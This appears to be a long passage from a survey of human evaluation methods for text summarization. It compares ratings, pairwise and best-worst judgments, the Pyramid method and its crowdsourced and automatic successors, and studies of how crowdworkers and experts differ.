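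Some sets of comparisons do not fit the model at all. For example, three judges might rank the summaries A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each judge is consistent, but two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The model can only give all three summaries the same score and predict a 50% chance that either summary in a pair is preferred.

The model also cannot distinguish uncertainty within each reader from disagreement between readers. A difference of 0.85 could mean that every reader would choose A seven times out of ten, or that 70% of readers would always choose A and 30% would always choose B, however many comparisons they made.

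### What a choice leaves out

The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change them. A new system can beat an old one 70% of the time whether both write excellent summaries or both write summaries too inaccurate to publish. To judge absolute quality, researchers can also rate some of the summaries, or include one whose quality they already know in the comparisons.

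A judge's choice doesn't show the reason for it either. The 70 people who preferred Summary A may have valued the bus route and the costs more than the length of the closure, or they may not have noticed the error. These explanations have opposite implications for improving the system, because in the first case readers accepted the error and in the second it misled them. Separate ratings would at least show whether judges gave A a low score for accuracy. In a single overall comparison, each judge has to weigh A's error against B's omissions and report only the result. Researchers can ask for one comparison on accuracy and another on coverage, but then they have to decide for themselves how much each one counts.

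### A test on factual consistency

Steen and Markert compared rating with ranking only for coherence and repetition. In *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) ran a similar test on whether summaries agreed with their sources. They took 100 articles from CNN/DailyMail and 100 from XSum, each with summaries by four abstractive systems: BART, PEGASUS, ProphetNet and BERTSUM. Workers on Mechanical Turk saw the article and either rated each summary from 1 to 5 or chose the most and least consistent of the four. Three workers judged each block of five articles. Like Steen and Markert, Tang and colleagues reported alpha for single summaries and split-half reliability for systems.

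Tang and colleagues also tried to improve both methods. They extended the rating scale to ten points, and they asked workers who made best-worst choices to score the gap between the best and worst summaries on a three-point scale. Tang and colleagues then gave larger gaps more weight when calculating the system scores.

| | CNN/DailyMail, alpha | CNN/DailyMail, split-half | XSum, alpha | XSum, split-half |
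|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, 5 points | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.93 |
| Best-worst | 0.16 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.90 |
| Rating, 10 points | 0.13 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Best-worst with size of gap | 0.29 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.93 |

On CNN/DailyMail, best-worst scaling did far better than either rating scale. On XSum, the three methods performed similarly, and the ten-point scale gave the most consistent system scores. Tang and colleagues attribute this difference between the datasets to how much the summaries varied. The four systems' average ratings on CNN/DailyMail lay between 3.86 and 4.02, and many summaries received a 4 or a 5. On XSum, where systems invent facts more often, the averages ranged from 2.79 to 3.43, and workers could see those differences without comparing summaries side by side. Workers also used more similar parts of the scale on XSum, where the ranges of scores that two workers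 gave overlapped by 88% on average, compared with 67% on CNN/DailyMail.

This explanation is hard to reconcile with Steen and Markert's result for repetition, where most summaries were also nearly flawless but ranking was less reliable than rating. One possible reason for the difference is that judges have no basis for ranking summaries that are all free of repetition, whereas small factual errors are easy to miss until another summary states the fact correctly. Best-worst scaling also requires less than a full ranking, because the judge doesn't have to order the middle two summaries.

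Workers who saw no factual errors may have chosen on some other basis, such as how closely a summary's wording followed the article. If they all used the same basis, their agreement would make best-worst scaling look more reliable without making it a better measure of accuracy.

### The effect of the interface

Small changes to a comparison task can also change how much judges agree. For *A Pilot Study on Annotation Interfaces for Summary Comparisons*, Gooding, Werner and Cărbune (2023) worked with six of Google's in-house annotators, who had all judged summaries for at least six months. The annotators chose the best of five summaries in the original interface, then helped the researchers design a new one. The new interface was easier to read, and when an annotator selected a word, it highlighted that word throughout the article and summaries. Three annotators judged the summaries of each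 of 500 documents with each interface.

The average kappa between pairs of annotators fell from 0.59 with the old interface to 0.46 with the new one. But the task had changed too, because annotators now chose as many top summaries as they liked and ranked them. This took longer and was probably harder, and the annotators had no experience with the new tool. Kappa rose to 0.52 over the last 100 items, which suggests that unfamiliarity explains part of the drop. The pilot cannot show how much of the rest came from the interface.

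The study by Gooding and colleagues showed that asking judges about an interface is a poor way to evaluate it. All six annotators said the highlighting was useful, yet one never used it. The researchers suspected that people who depended on the work felt obliged to praise the tool. The annotators' behavior was more informative. How often they changed their minds about the best summary was significantly related to how well they agreed, so logging these changes could help researchers find the difficult items.

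### Judges with different tastes

Trained annotators can also disagree because they want different things from a summary. Two studies of OpenAI's GPT-3 and its later versions suggest that such disagreement became more noticeable as systems improved.

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) compared summaries by GPT-3 and two other systems, BRIO and T0, on 100 recent CNN articles and 100 recent BBC articles. For each article, three crowdworkers chose the best and worst summaries, with ties allowed. The researchers deliberately left quality undefined and asked the workers to choose what they would like to see when browsing the web, and to explain their choices in writing. By majority vote, GPT-3's summary was the best for 58% of the CNN articles and 57% of the BBC articles, while the runners-up reached 36% and 30% respectively.

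However, the three judges unanimously chose GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and the runner-up got at least one vote for best summary on more than 60%. The judges mentioned different virtues in their written explanations, and Goyal and colleagues concluded that people do not share one definition of a good summary. But each person judged only five articles, too few to show whether someone who preferred another system consistently liked its style or just liked a few of its summaries.

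In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) had six people judge the same 100 pairs of summaries. In each pair, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions wrote one summary and a freelance writer wrote the other. The team hired the writers because the existing references were poor; crowdworkers had found only 37% of XSum's references faithful to the article. To keep length from deciding the comparisons, the researchers matched the summaries at just over 50 words on average, which meant asking the model for 25 words. Judges did not know who had written which summary and could declare a tie.

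Overall, the judges liked the model's and the writers' summaries equally, but their agreement with each other was barely above chance, with an alpha of 0.07 for overall preference. Zhang and colleagues found that individual judges had stable preferences that leaned in different directions. If the judges had been guessing because the summaries were so similar, each judge's choices should have split about evenly. The tie therefore came partly from averaging opposing preferences.

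The evidence about any one judge is weaker. One judge had also written some of the summaries, paraphrasing heavily, but preferred the model's summaries 57% of the time, even though these copied much more from the articles. Zhang and colleagues see this as a gap between how people write and what they like to read. But tossing a coin for each of 100 pairs would favor one side or the other at least that strongly about one time in five.

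The same judges agreed more when asked a narrower question, which summary contained more facts (alpha was 0.32). This suggests that carelessness was not the main cause of the low agreement on overall preference. The comparison is not entirely fair, however, because the researchers had screened the judges with test questions about informativeness and rejected applicants whose answers differed too much from their own. The researchers had also considered separate questions on coherence and relevance, but dropped them because judges in a pilot could not tell these qualities apart from their overall preference.

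### Ratings and comparisons since 2025

Recent studies in other fields have mostly found that comparisons produce more agreement than ratings, but the advantage varies widely, and part of it may come from judges favoring longer texts. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, individual judges' rankings of paintings correlated with the consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 when they compared pairs and at 0.71 to 0.87 when they gave scores. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports that eight people judged image captions faster and more consistently by comparing them than by rating them. That study converted each person's ratings into comparisons before measuring agreement, so it measured agreement the same way for both methods.

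Song and colleagues found a much smaller gain. Their translators either marked every error in one translation at a time, marked the errors in two translations side by side, or chose the better of two. For translations from Chinese to English, alpha was 0.22, 0.25 and 0.24 respectively, and from English to German it was 0.23, 0.36 and 0.24. Choosing the better translation cost about a third less than marking errors in single translations, but it hardly improved agreement. Translators agreed most when they marked errors side by side, which also made their marking more consistent. When two Chinese-to-English translations shared an error, translators marked the same words in both 27% of the time if they saw them separately and 68% of the time if they saw them together. Practice may have helped, since the translators had done the single-translation task a year earlier.

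The largest of these experiments used legal work. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instructed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality. They could then check judgments against the intended order as well as against each other. Fifty-one lawyers either compared the results in pairs or scored them with rubrics, detailed checklists written for each task by other legal experts. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of comparisons, while rubric scores ranked it higher only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 4.7 minutes to score a document and 1.9 minutes to compare a pair. The advantage of comparisons was smallest among the most senior lawyers.

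But the better documents were also longer. Yang and colleagues had the model rewrite the weaker document in 300 pairs to reverse the length difference, then asked lawyers to judge again. They estimated that length was associated with about 66% of the preference for better documents beyond the 50% expected by chance. If that share applies to all the comparisons, only about 6 of the 17 percentage points above chance are unrelated to length, which would leave a success rate of about 56%. That is close to the rubrics' 54%, although length may have affected the rubric scores too. A preference for length isn't necessarily a mistake, because a thorough legal analysis often has to be longer.

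Comparisons may make such surface differences more influential. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) tested language models as judges and found that seeing two answers together could amplify unimportant differences in tone or style. None of these newer experiments used summaries. The problem could be worse for summaries, because a longer one has room for more of the source, but a summary is also meant to be short.

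## Counting content: the Pyramid method and its successors

When judges rate or compare whole summaries, each must decide how much every omission matters. Counting content replaces that broad judgment with many narrow ones. For the Harwick bridge item, a judge would check whether a summary says that the bridge will close, whether it says for how long, and so on. The best-known procedure of this kind is the Pyramid method, which Ani Nenkova and Rebecca Passonneau of Columbia University described in a technical report in 2003 and a conference paper in 2004.

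### Why one reference is not enough

Nenkova and Passonneau wanted to replace the way NIST scored content at DUC. Until 2004, NIST used one human-written summary per topic as the reference, and software cut it into pieces about the length of a clause. For each piece, an assessor estimated how much of its meaning the new summary expressed. The new summary's score was the average of these estimates.

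Competent writers could score badly on this measure. Passonneau and Nenkova (2003), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Human- or Machine-Generated Summaries*, looked at a topic on democracy in China for which four people had written summaries. NIST used one as the reference, and the other three scored 0.28, 0.27 and 0.13 out of 1. In an analysis of the 2001 conference, cited in *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007), the choice of reference affected scores more than the choice of summarizer did.

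Nenkova and Passonneau doubted that a single best reference existed, so they used the variation between writers. If four people summarize the same documents independently, a fact all four include is probably more important than a fact only one includes. The number of writers who chose a fact can therefore serve as its weight, so no judge has to rate its importance.

### From references to a score

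An annotator first reads all the references for a topic to find information they share. Each piece of information becomes a summary content unit (SCU), which is no longer than a clause and may be worded differently in each reference. In a set of six summaries about an industrial espionage case, one writer mentioned "the hiring of Jose Ignacio Lopez" by Volkswagen, and another wrote that "he left GM for VW". The annotator treated both phrases as the same unit, "Lopez left GM for VW". All six summaries conveyed it, so its weight was 6. Only three gave the date, March 1993, so it became a separate unit with a weight of 3. If a sentence's content appears in only one reference, the annotator splits the sentence into clauses, each with a weight of 1.

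The units form tiers by weight, usually with few at the top and many at the bottom, which gives the method its name. For a topic on Philippine Airlines, Passonneau and Nenkova found 2 units that all four references shared, 6 that three shared, 12 that two shared, and 15 that appeared in only one.

Suppose that four people summarize the Harwick item, and that their summaries produce this smaller pyramid:

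| Weight | Units |
|---|---|
| 4 | The Mill Street bridge will close |
| 3 | The closure will last six months; the supports have cracks |
| 2 | The closure starts on 1 March; buses will take another route; the repair will cost £2 million |
| 1 | Harwick's council voted for the closure; the vote was on Tuesday; engineers found the cracks; they found them in December; two supports have cracks; the new bus route is Station Road; the county will share the cost; its share is half |

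To score a new summary, an annotator marks the units it conveys and adds up their weights. Summary B reads "Harwick's council voted on Tuesday to close the Mill Street bridge from 1 March." It conveys the closure (4), the starting date (2), the council's decision (1) and the day of the vote (1), for a total of 8. The four heaviest units in the pyramid total 12 (4 + 3 + 3 + 2), so Summary B scores 8/12, or 0.67.

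In general, the Pyramid score is *D*/Max, where *D* is the total weight of the units in the summary and Max is the highest total possible for a summary with *X* units. If |*T<sub>i</sub>*| is the number of units with weight *i*, then

Max = Σ<sub>*i*>*j*</sub> *i* |*T<sub>i</sub>*| + *j* (*X* − Σ<sub>*i*>*j*</sub> |*T<sub>i</sub>*|)

The best summary includes every unit above tier *j* and takes its remaining units from tier *j*. In the example, the top two tiers hold only three units, so a four-unit summary needs one more from tier 2, and Max is 4 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 2 × (4 − 3) = 12. Any of the three units in tier 2 will do, so three summaries with different content can all get a perfect score, which was impossible with a single reference.

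Nenkova and colleagues also defined a modified score, which sets *X* to the average number of units in the references instead of the number in the new summary. A unit's weight is the number of references that contain it. The weights in the Harwick pyramid add up to 24, so the four references average six units each. The six heaviest units have a total weight of 16, so Summary B's modified score is 8/16, or 0.50.

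The difference between the two versions is clearer with more summaries. Summary A conveys eight units from the pyramid. It also wrongly gives the length of the closure as six weeks, and this error counts as a ninth unit, with a weight of zero because it matches nothing in the pyramid.

| | Total weight | Original score | Modified score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Mill Street bridge will close." | 4 | 4/4 = 1.00 | 4/16 = 0.25 |
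| Summary B | 8 | 8/12 = 0.67 | 8/16 = 0.50 |
| Summary A | 16 | 16/19 = 0.84 | 16/16 = 1.00 |

The original score works like precision, so a summary can score well with very little content if all of it is important. The modified score works like recall. A summary scores well if it covers as much important content as the references do, and extra material does not lower the score. At DUC 2005, the modified score correlated better with two assessors' responsiveness ratings (0.81 and 0.90) than the original did (0.77 and 0.86). It also takes less work, because annotators do not have to divide content outside the pyramid into units, which many of them had been unsure how to do.

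### Annotators and references

The scores depend on two tasks, building the pyramid and matching summaries to it. Passonneau and Nenkova tested the first by separately annotating the four references on Philippine Airlines. One of them found 33 units and the other 37, mostly because they disagreed about when to split a unit. For each reference, the scores from the two pyramids differed by no more than 0.08. But they had invented the method, so other annotators might agree less.

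DUC 2005 was a harder test of the second task, matching summaries to pyramids. A Columbia team built pyramids for 20 topics, and 26 conference participants and other volunteers did the matching. On six topics, two annotators worked independently on the same 27 summaries. Their agreement on which units the summaries contained, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.49 to 0.68. The resulting scores agreed better, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.95 for the modified version of the pyramid score.

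Nenkova and colleagues considered this reliable, especially for untrained people working under time pressure. But the two annotators' scores for a summary differed by about 0.06 on average, which was also the smallest difference the researchers considered meaningful. Changing the annotator could therefore affect a comparison of two individual summaries, although such errors would partly cancel out in a system's average over 20 topics.

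The number of references matters too. For three topics, Nenkova and colleagues collected ten human-written summaries each, then scored some of them against pyramids made from different subsets of the others. With a single reference, one summary's score ranged from about 0.3 to nearly 0.8, depending on which reference they used. They took scores from nine references as the standard and counted how often smaller pyramids led to a different conclusion:

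| References | Reversed the order of two summaries | Any wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 35% |
| 2 | 3% | 26% |
| 3 | 1% | 18% |
| 4 | 0% | 14% |
| 5 | 0% | 10% |

The last column also includes cases where a pyramid missed a real difference or found one between summaries that were about equal. Nenkova and colleagues concluded that four or five references were the best compromise between stability and cost. However, some of the improvement with larger subsets occurs because they share more references with the nine-reference standard.

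Simone Teufel and Hans van Halteren, who studied a similar method, concluded in 2004 that 20 to 30 references were necessary. They disagreed with Nenkova and colleagues mainly because they wanted the complete ranking of summaries to stay the same, even among summaries with almost equal scores. Nenkova and colleagues treated differences below 0.06 as ties. If six summaries score from 0.64 to 0.69 and a new set of references reverses their order, Teufel and van Halteren would count that as a complete change in the ranking, but Nenkova and colleagues would not count it as a change. Four references may therefore be enough to separate good summaries from bad ones, but not to rank several good ones.

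The Pyramid method takes a lot of skilled work. Someone has to write four or more references per topic, and annotators have to learn a long set of guidelines. At DUC 2005, the double-annotated topics had between 88 and 171 units, and the annotators checked them all against 27 summaries of 250 words. The method remained largely confined to NIST's evaluations.

### LitePyramid

*Crowdsourcing Lightweight Pyramids for Manual Summary Evaluation* (Shapira, Gabay and colleagues, 2019) redesigned both tasks for workers on Mechanical Turk, in a version known as LitePyramid. Two workers each copied eight short, single-fact statements from every reference. The researchers removed duplicates within each reference, which left about 51 statements for a topic with four references, and drew a random sample of 32. For each sampled statement, five other workers read a system's summary and decided whether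 the statement followed from it. The summary's score was the share of statements that the majority found in it.

Nobody had to merge statements from different references or assign weights, the hardest parts of the original method. Sampling indirectly gave more weight to facts found in more references. Each statement had a 63% chance of selection (32/51), so a fact that workers had extracted once from each of the four references would appear in the sample about 2.5 times on average, while a fact extracted from only one would appear 0.63 times.

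Shapira and colleagues compared the resulting system scores with those from the original Pyramid method. On DUC 2006 data, the correlation was 0.74, while responsiveness ratings by NIST's assessors correlated with the original Pyramid scores at 0.60. On half the topics from 2005, both correlations were 0.81. When the researchers repeated the evaluation of eight systems with LitePyramid, scores changed by 10% on average, compared with 24% in an earlier study that asked crowdworkers for responsiveness ratings.

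The first comparison favors LitePyramid because the standard also counted content units from the same references. Assessors may have given lower responsiveness ratings to summaries that omitted something they wanted, even if no reference included it. The repeated evaluation is better evidence that narrow questions made crowdworkers more consistent.

Crowdworkers made the method affordable, though still not cheap. Extracting the statements cost $4.80 per topic, and evaluating one system on 20 topics cost $108. Using three workers per statement instead of five would have saved money, but it lowered the correlations by six to eight points. On some topics the random sample also missed important information, which unfairly reduced the scores of systems that included it.

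### Atomic content units and RoSE

CNN/DailyMail, which most researchers were using by then, has only one reference per article. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, adapted LitePyramid to it by extracting all the units from each reference, about 10.5 on average, and asking four crowdworkers to check each summary. With one reference, every unit has the same weight, so the score no longer reflects which facts several writers considered important. It depends on one person's choice of content, which is the problem the Pyramid method was supposed to solve.

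Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, used the same approach on a larger scale for RoSE, a collection of about 22,000 scored summaries from 28 systems. The source texts were news articles from CNN/DailyMail and XSum and conversations from SamSum. The researchers spent about 150 hours writing the units, and Mechanical Turk workers decided whether each summary contained them. The researchers called these atomic content units (ACUs), meaning facts that judges can check reliably without splitting them further, but acknowledged that a practical definition might be impossible.

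The basic ACU score is the share of the reference's units that appear in the summary. Since a longer summary has room for more units, Liu and colleagues also calculated a normalized score, which reduces the score of any summary longer than its reference:

normalized score = e<sup>min(0, (1 − *s*/*r*)/*α*)</sup> × ACU score

Here *s* and *r* are the lengths of the summary and the reference in words, and *α* controls the size of the penalty. The researchers chose *α* so that the normalized scores no longer correlated with length. They set *α* to 2 on CNN/DailyMail, so a summary twice as long as its reference kept e<sup>−0.5</sup>, or 61%, of its score.

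Alpha was 0.75 for single units and 0.76 for the scores of whole summaries, far higher than for most ratings. This measures agreement about matching, not about which units to write, because one researcher wrote the units for each reference and all the workers received the same list.

Liu and colleagues also asked workers from the same pool to score summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles from 1 to 5 in three other ways. They rated how good each summary seemed without seeing the article, how well it captured the article's key points, or how similar its content was to the reference's. This table shows the results for twelve systems trained for summarization. The last two columns are correlations between system averages. Except for alpha, the figures for unit counts use the normalized score.

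| Task | Alpha | Correlation with length | Correlation with unit counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate without the article | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
| Rate against the article | 0.22 | 0.88 | −0.09 |
| Rate against the reference | 0.27 | −0.55 | 0.76 |
| Count units | 0.76 | −0.30 | – |

When workers rated summaries against the article, their ratings correlated at 0.93 with those of workers who had not seen it. The workers may have relied mainly on general impressions, including a preference for longer texts. But a longer summary can cover more of the article, and a good summary might look good whether or not the worker has read the article. A small check on four workers supports the first explanation. Their ratings against the article correlated at 0.40 with their own ratings without it, but only 0.19 with other workers' ratings against the article.

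The choice of task even reversed the ranking of systems. Among four systems that included GPT-3, workers gave GPT-3 the highest average when they rated summaries against the article (3.76), and they rated the references lowest (2.94). GPT-3 came last in the unit counts, with 27% of the references' units compared with 43% for BRIO, a system trained on such references. Liu and colleagues warn that models trained on human feedback may do well in open-ended ratings because they match judges' general tastes. Their results also suggest a problem with the unit counts, which measured how closely each system followed references that the same workers had rated lowest. High agreement among workers does not show which measure is more valid.

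RoSE's size did give it a clear advantage in detecting small differences between systems. When two systems were one or two points apart on ROUGE-1 recall, an evaluation had about a 20% chance of finding a significant difference with 100 articles and about a 50% chance with 500.

### Questions and answers as units

Unit counts also give no credit for a unit that a summary only partly conveys. If a reference says that a British firm developed a vaccine, and a summary says that the vaccine took 30 years to develop, the summary gets no credit for the unit "British firm developed the vaccine". *QAPyramid* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) used smaller units to give partial credit. For each verb in the reference, a crowdworker wrote questions about who did what to whom, when and where, and answered them from the reference. The summary above would get credit for the answer to "What did someone develop?"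 but not for the answer to "Who developed something?"

This rule also gives workers a clearer idea of what counts as a unit. Two other workers checked each question and agreed in 90.7% of cases. Zhang, Wan and colleagues kept only the pairs that both considered valid. The references averaged 17 question-answer pairs, compared with 11 atomic content units for the same articles. When workers checked ten systems' summaries of 50 articles for these pairs, alpha was 0.74, about the same as in RoSE. In 21% of cases, a summary contained some but not all of the pairs for a verb and so received partial credit.

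The rule is less suited to sentences without verbs, which are common in news summaries, and the researchers had to write some pairs by hand. It also makes an event that the reference describes in detail contribute more to the score than one it mentions briefly, because every pair has equal weight.

The newer language models did well on this measure. GPT-4 conveyed 55% of the pairs and BRIO 56%, although GPT-4's ROUGE-2 score was about half of BRIO's (0.13 compared with 0.24). Llama-3-8B scored 54%, but its summaries averaged 273 words or word fragments, partly because it sometimes repeated itself. Penalties for length and repetition reduced its score to 40%.

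### Automatic units

One program can now write the units, and another can check whether they follow from the summary. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) tested how much the quality of the units matters. They compared human-written units with several automatic kinds, including units written by OpenAI's GPT-4, then a leading model, and used whole sentences from the references as a simple baseline. A single model checked all of them against the summaries, and the researchers measured how well the results correlated with human Pyramid scores.

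For ranking systems, the choice hardly mattered. Human-written units, GPT-4's units and whole sentences all correlated with the human scores at 0.92 or higher. There were larger differences for ranking single summaries of the same source:

| Units | XSum | CNN/DailyMail | TAC 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.70 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| GPT-4 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| Whole sentences | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.73 |

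Nawrath and colleagues concluded that content units help most in ranking short summaries. On XSum, where the references average 21 words in two sentences, splitting them into units nearly doubled the correlation. One wrong detail keeps a whole sentence from matching, and when there are only two sentences to check, that can hide most of what a summary got right. On TAC 2009, the sentence baseline did almost as well as human-written units. But TAC 2009 also has four references per topic, 27 sentences in all, so the result may be due to the number of references as well as the length of the summaries.

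The comparison somewhat favors human-written units, because people used those same units to produce the reference Pyramid scores. The model that checked the units was also trained on human-written examples. Three of the researchers rated a sample of units for clarity and accuracy and found GPT-4's about as good as the human-written ones.

*SCURank* (2026) extends the idea from evaluation to training. It splits several candidate summaries of a text into content units, uses the units to rank the candidates, and then trains a model through contrastive learning to favor the higher-ranked ones. A bias in the ranking could therefore affect how the model writes, as well as the scores it receives.

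### What unit counts leave out

Unit counts are a poor measure of a summary's accuracy. Summary A gives the wrong length for the closure but still gets a perfect modified score, because it conveys enough other units to compensate. The original score penalizes the error no more than it would a true but unimportant detail. Passonneau and Nenkova mentioned in a footnote that incorrect information could have a negative weight, but noted that automatic summaries rarely contained any. That was reasonable for the extractive systems of 2003, but not for the abstractive ones that followed. A summary also gets credit for repeating a mistake in the reference, because the units match.

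The counts also don't reflect how well a summary is written. They don't depend on the order of the units, so a summary could begin with the new bus route and mention the bridge closure last without losing any points. An ungrammatical list of facts can score as well as a clear paragraph if annotators can still recognize the units. Nenkova and Passonneau intended the method to measure only the choice of content.

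Even as a measure of content, the method gives no credit for good material that none of the reference writers chose. More references reduce this problem but do not remove it. When van Halteren and Teufel collected 50 summaries of one 600-word text, they kept finding new facts as they added summaries. A typical summary contained 32 to 55 facts, and 40 summaries together contained 256. Passonneau and Nenkova asked people to write new summaries after reading the four existing ones, and sometimes all the new summaries included a unit that only one of the original writers had chosen. Its weight of 1 apparently depended on who had written the references, and without that one writer's summary, it would have had no weight.

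## Experiments that compared crowdworkers with experts

By 2010, researchers had found that crowdworkers' combined answers could come close to experts' answers on several language tasks, at a much lower cost. Gillick and Liu were the first to test this for summaries, in *Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (2010). They estimated that a judge needs about 25 minutes to read the ten news articles on a typical TAC topic, and 5 more to assess each 100-word summary. At that rate, comparing two systems on 30 topics takes 17.5 hours.

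### TAC's judgments, repeated on Mechanical Turk

The experts in this experiment were the eight assessors who judged summaries for the 2009 conference. They gave each summary a score from 1 ("very poor") to 10 ("very good") for overall quality, and another for linguistic quality. Only one assessor judged each summary, so nobody can calculate how well the assessors agreed. But 226 pairs of submitted summaries were identical, and the assessor gave both copies the same overall score just over half the time. The two scores differed by 0.54 points on average.

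Gillick and Liu chose eight systems that covered the full range of the assessors' scores. One was a baseline that copied the opening sentences of the most recent article. Workers on Mechanical Turk then scored these systems' summaries on all 44 topics for the same two qualities and for content. To save time, the workers were shown the topic, two reference summaries and the new summary, but not the news articles. Two workers scored each summary for 7 cents apiece, and the whole evaluation cost $55. Gillick and Liu rejected nearly 30% of the work because the worker had finished in under 25 seconds, usually after entering 10s throughout. When they tried paying 10 cents, they had to reject more.

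They had first asked workers to compare two summaries at a time, but many of the answers were inconsistent. A single worker might prefer *y* to *x* and *z* to *y*, but also *x* to *z*. The final version therefore used ratings, which also made the results easier to compare with the assessors' scores:

| System | Overall, experts | Overall, workers | Linguistic, experts | Linguistic, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
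| A | 5.16 | 7.03 | 5.64 | 7.27 |
| B | 4.84 | 6.78 | 5.27 | 6.97 |
| C | 4.50 | 6.51 | 4.93 | 6.85 |
| D | 4.20 | 6.15 | 4.09 | 6.59 |
| E | 3.91 | 6.19 | 4.70 | 6.54 |
| F (baseline) | 3.64 | 7.06 | 6.70 | 7.78 |
| G | 3.57 | 5.82 | 3.43 | 6.33 |
| H | 3.20 | 5.75 | 5.23 | 6.06 |

The experts and the crowdworkers both thought the baseline's summaries read best. But the experts ranked the baseline sixth for overall quality, significantly below A, B and C, while the workers ranked it first, though not significantly above those three systems. Gillick and Liu concluded that the workers could not reproduce the experts' ranking, and they doubted that adding more workers per summary would help.

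The baseline accounts for most of the disagreement, however. The rank correlation between the two columns of overall scores is 0.62, but it rises to 0.96 without the baseline, because the only remaining difference is that D and E swap places. Gillick and Liu also adjusted the scores for the workers and topics that each system happened to get. With their adjusted ranking, the correlations are 0.55 and 0.89. So the workers put the other seven systems in roughly the same order as the experts did. They separated those systems less clearly, since their scores produced only four significant differences and the experts' scores produced ten. The workers' mistake about the baseline is still serious, because an evaluation should detect a summary that reads well but does not answer the question.

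Workers' scores were noisy, and two workers who scored the same summary differed by an average of 2.4 points on overall quality. Some workers were much more generous than others, with personal averages from 1.0 to 9.5, compared with 3.0 to 6.1 for the assessors. Gillick and Liu took this as a sign that the assessors shared a standard that the workers lacked. But the average worker scored only about five summaries, while each assessor scored hundreds, so the workers' averages would have varied more even if everyone had used the same standard.

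A similar problem affects the regression analysis. The identity of the judge explained 44% of the variance in the workers' overall scores and 28% in the experts'. The analysis used 352 worker scores, one per summary, and well over 100 people took part in the evaluation. If 100 people had given those 352 scores at random, the identity of the judge would still appear to explain about 28% of the variance. The system that wrote the summary explained 13% of the variance for the experts and only 5% for the workers. These figures are better evidence because there were few systems relative to the number of scores.

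Gillick and Liu suggested that readability mattered more to amateurs than to experts, or that amateurs found it easier to judge. The workers also seemed to have trouble separating readability from content. For example, they gave System A an average of 7.27 for both. Gillick and Liu proposed giving workers a task that isolates content, such as the Pyramid method, or asking them to answer questions using the summary. They also advised researchers to have non-experts score some summaries that experts have already judged.

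*Reliability of human evaluation for text summarization* (Iskender, Polzehl and Möller, 2021) objected that Gillick and Liu had not reported the number of workers per summary. In fact, Gillick and Liu stated that there were two. It would be fairer to object that two was too few, or that the workers had not taken a test and only needed to have had at least 96% of their work approved by earlier clients.

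### SummEval's two panels

A decade later, Fabbri and colleagues compared the two groups under more similar conditions in SummEval. Five crowdworkers and three experts rated the same 1,600 summaries, which 16 systems wrote for 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Both groups had the same instructions and, unlike Gillick and Liu's workers, could read the source article. Two of the experts had written papers on summarization for academic conferences, and the third had written a senior thesis on it. The crowdworkers came from Mechanical Turk, lived in the United States, the United Kingdom or Australia, and earned about $12 an hour.

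Only the experts had a second round. When two experts' scores differed by more than two points, the expert with the outlying score rechecked it if the other two were within a point of each other. If there was no clear outlier, all three rechecked their scores. They could see each other's first-round scores while rechecking. Fabbri and colleagues acknowledged that seeing these could pull the new scores toward the average, and encouraged the experts to remain critical.

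| Judges | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.49 |
| Experts, first round | 0.41 |
| Experts, second round | 0.71 |

When everyone worked alone, the experts agreed with each other slightly less than the crowdworkers did. In the second round, the experts reviewed their largest disagreements, which was bound to raise their agreement somewhat. It rose to 0.71, well above the crowd's, but this does not show that experts are naturally more consistent, because the crowdworkers might also have agreed better after a second look.

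Fabbri and colleagues then averaged each group's scores for every summary and found that the correlation between the two sets of averages was close to zero. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) recalculated the correlation for each dimension and found values from 0.006 to 0.072, but noted that the groups differed in procedure as well as in training. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that the crowd's agreement with the experts on fluency was worse than chance, with an alpha of −0.39.

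Two summaries of one article show the kind of problem that experts penalized and crowdworkers did not. The article is about a guard at Buckingham Palace who slipped on a manhole cover while a tourist was filming. The first summary tells the story clearly. The second starts with the tourist and continues with "he lost his footing", as if the tourist had fallen. It also claims that "the entire incident was caught on a manhole cover". These are the average scores:

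| | Clear summary, experts | Clear summary, workers | Faulty summary, experts | Faulty summary, workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 5.0 | 3.4 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| Consistency | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| Fluency | 5.0 | 3.4 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Relevance | 5.0 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.0 |

The experts scored the faulty summary three points lower than the clear one for consistency, but only 0.3 points lower for fluency, because its sentences are grammatical. The workers scored it at most 0.4 points lower on any measure, and slightly higher for relevance. Fabbri and colleagues found a similar difference for a reference summary about a soccer player, which ended with "click here for the latest manchester united news". For relevance, the experts gave it an average of 2.3 and the workers gave it 4.4. The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common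 it was. The evidence for that is the near-zero correlation over all 1,600 summaries.

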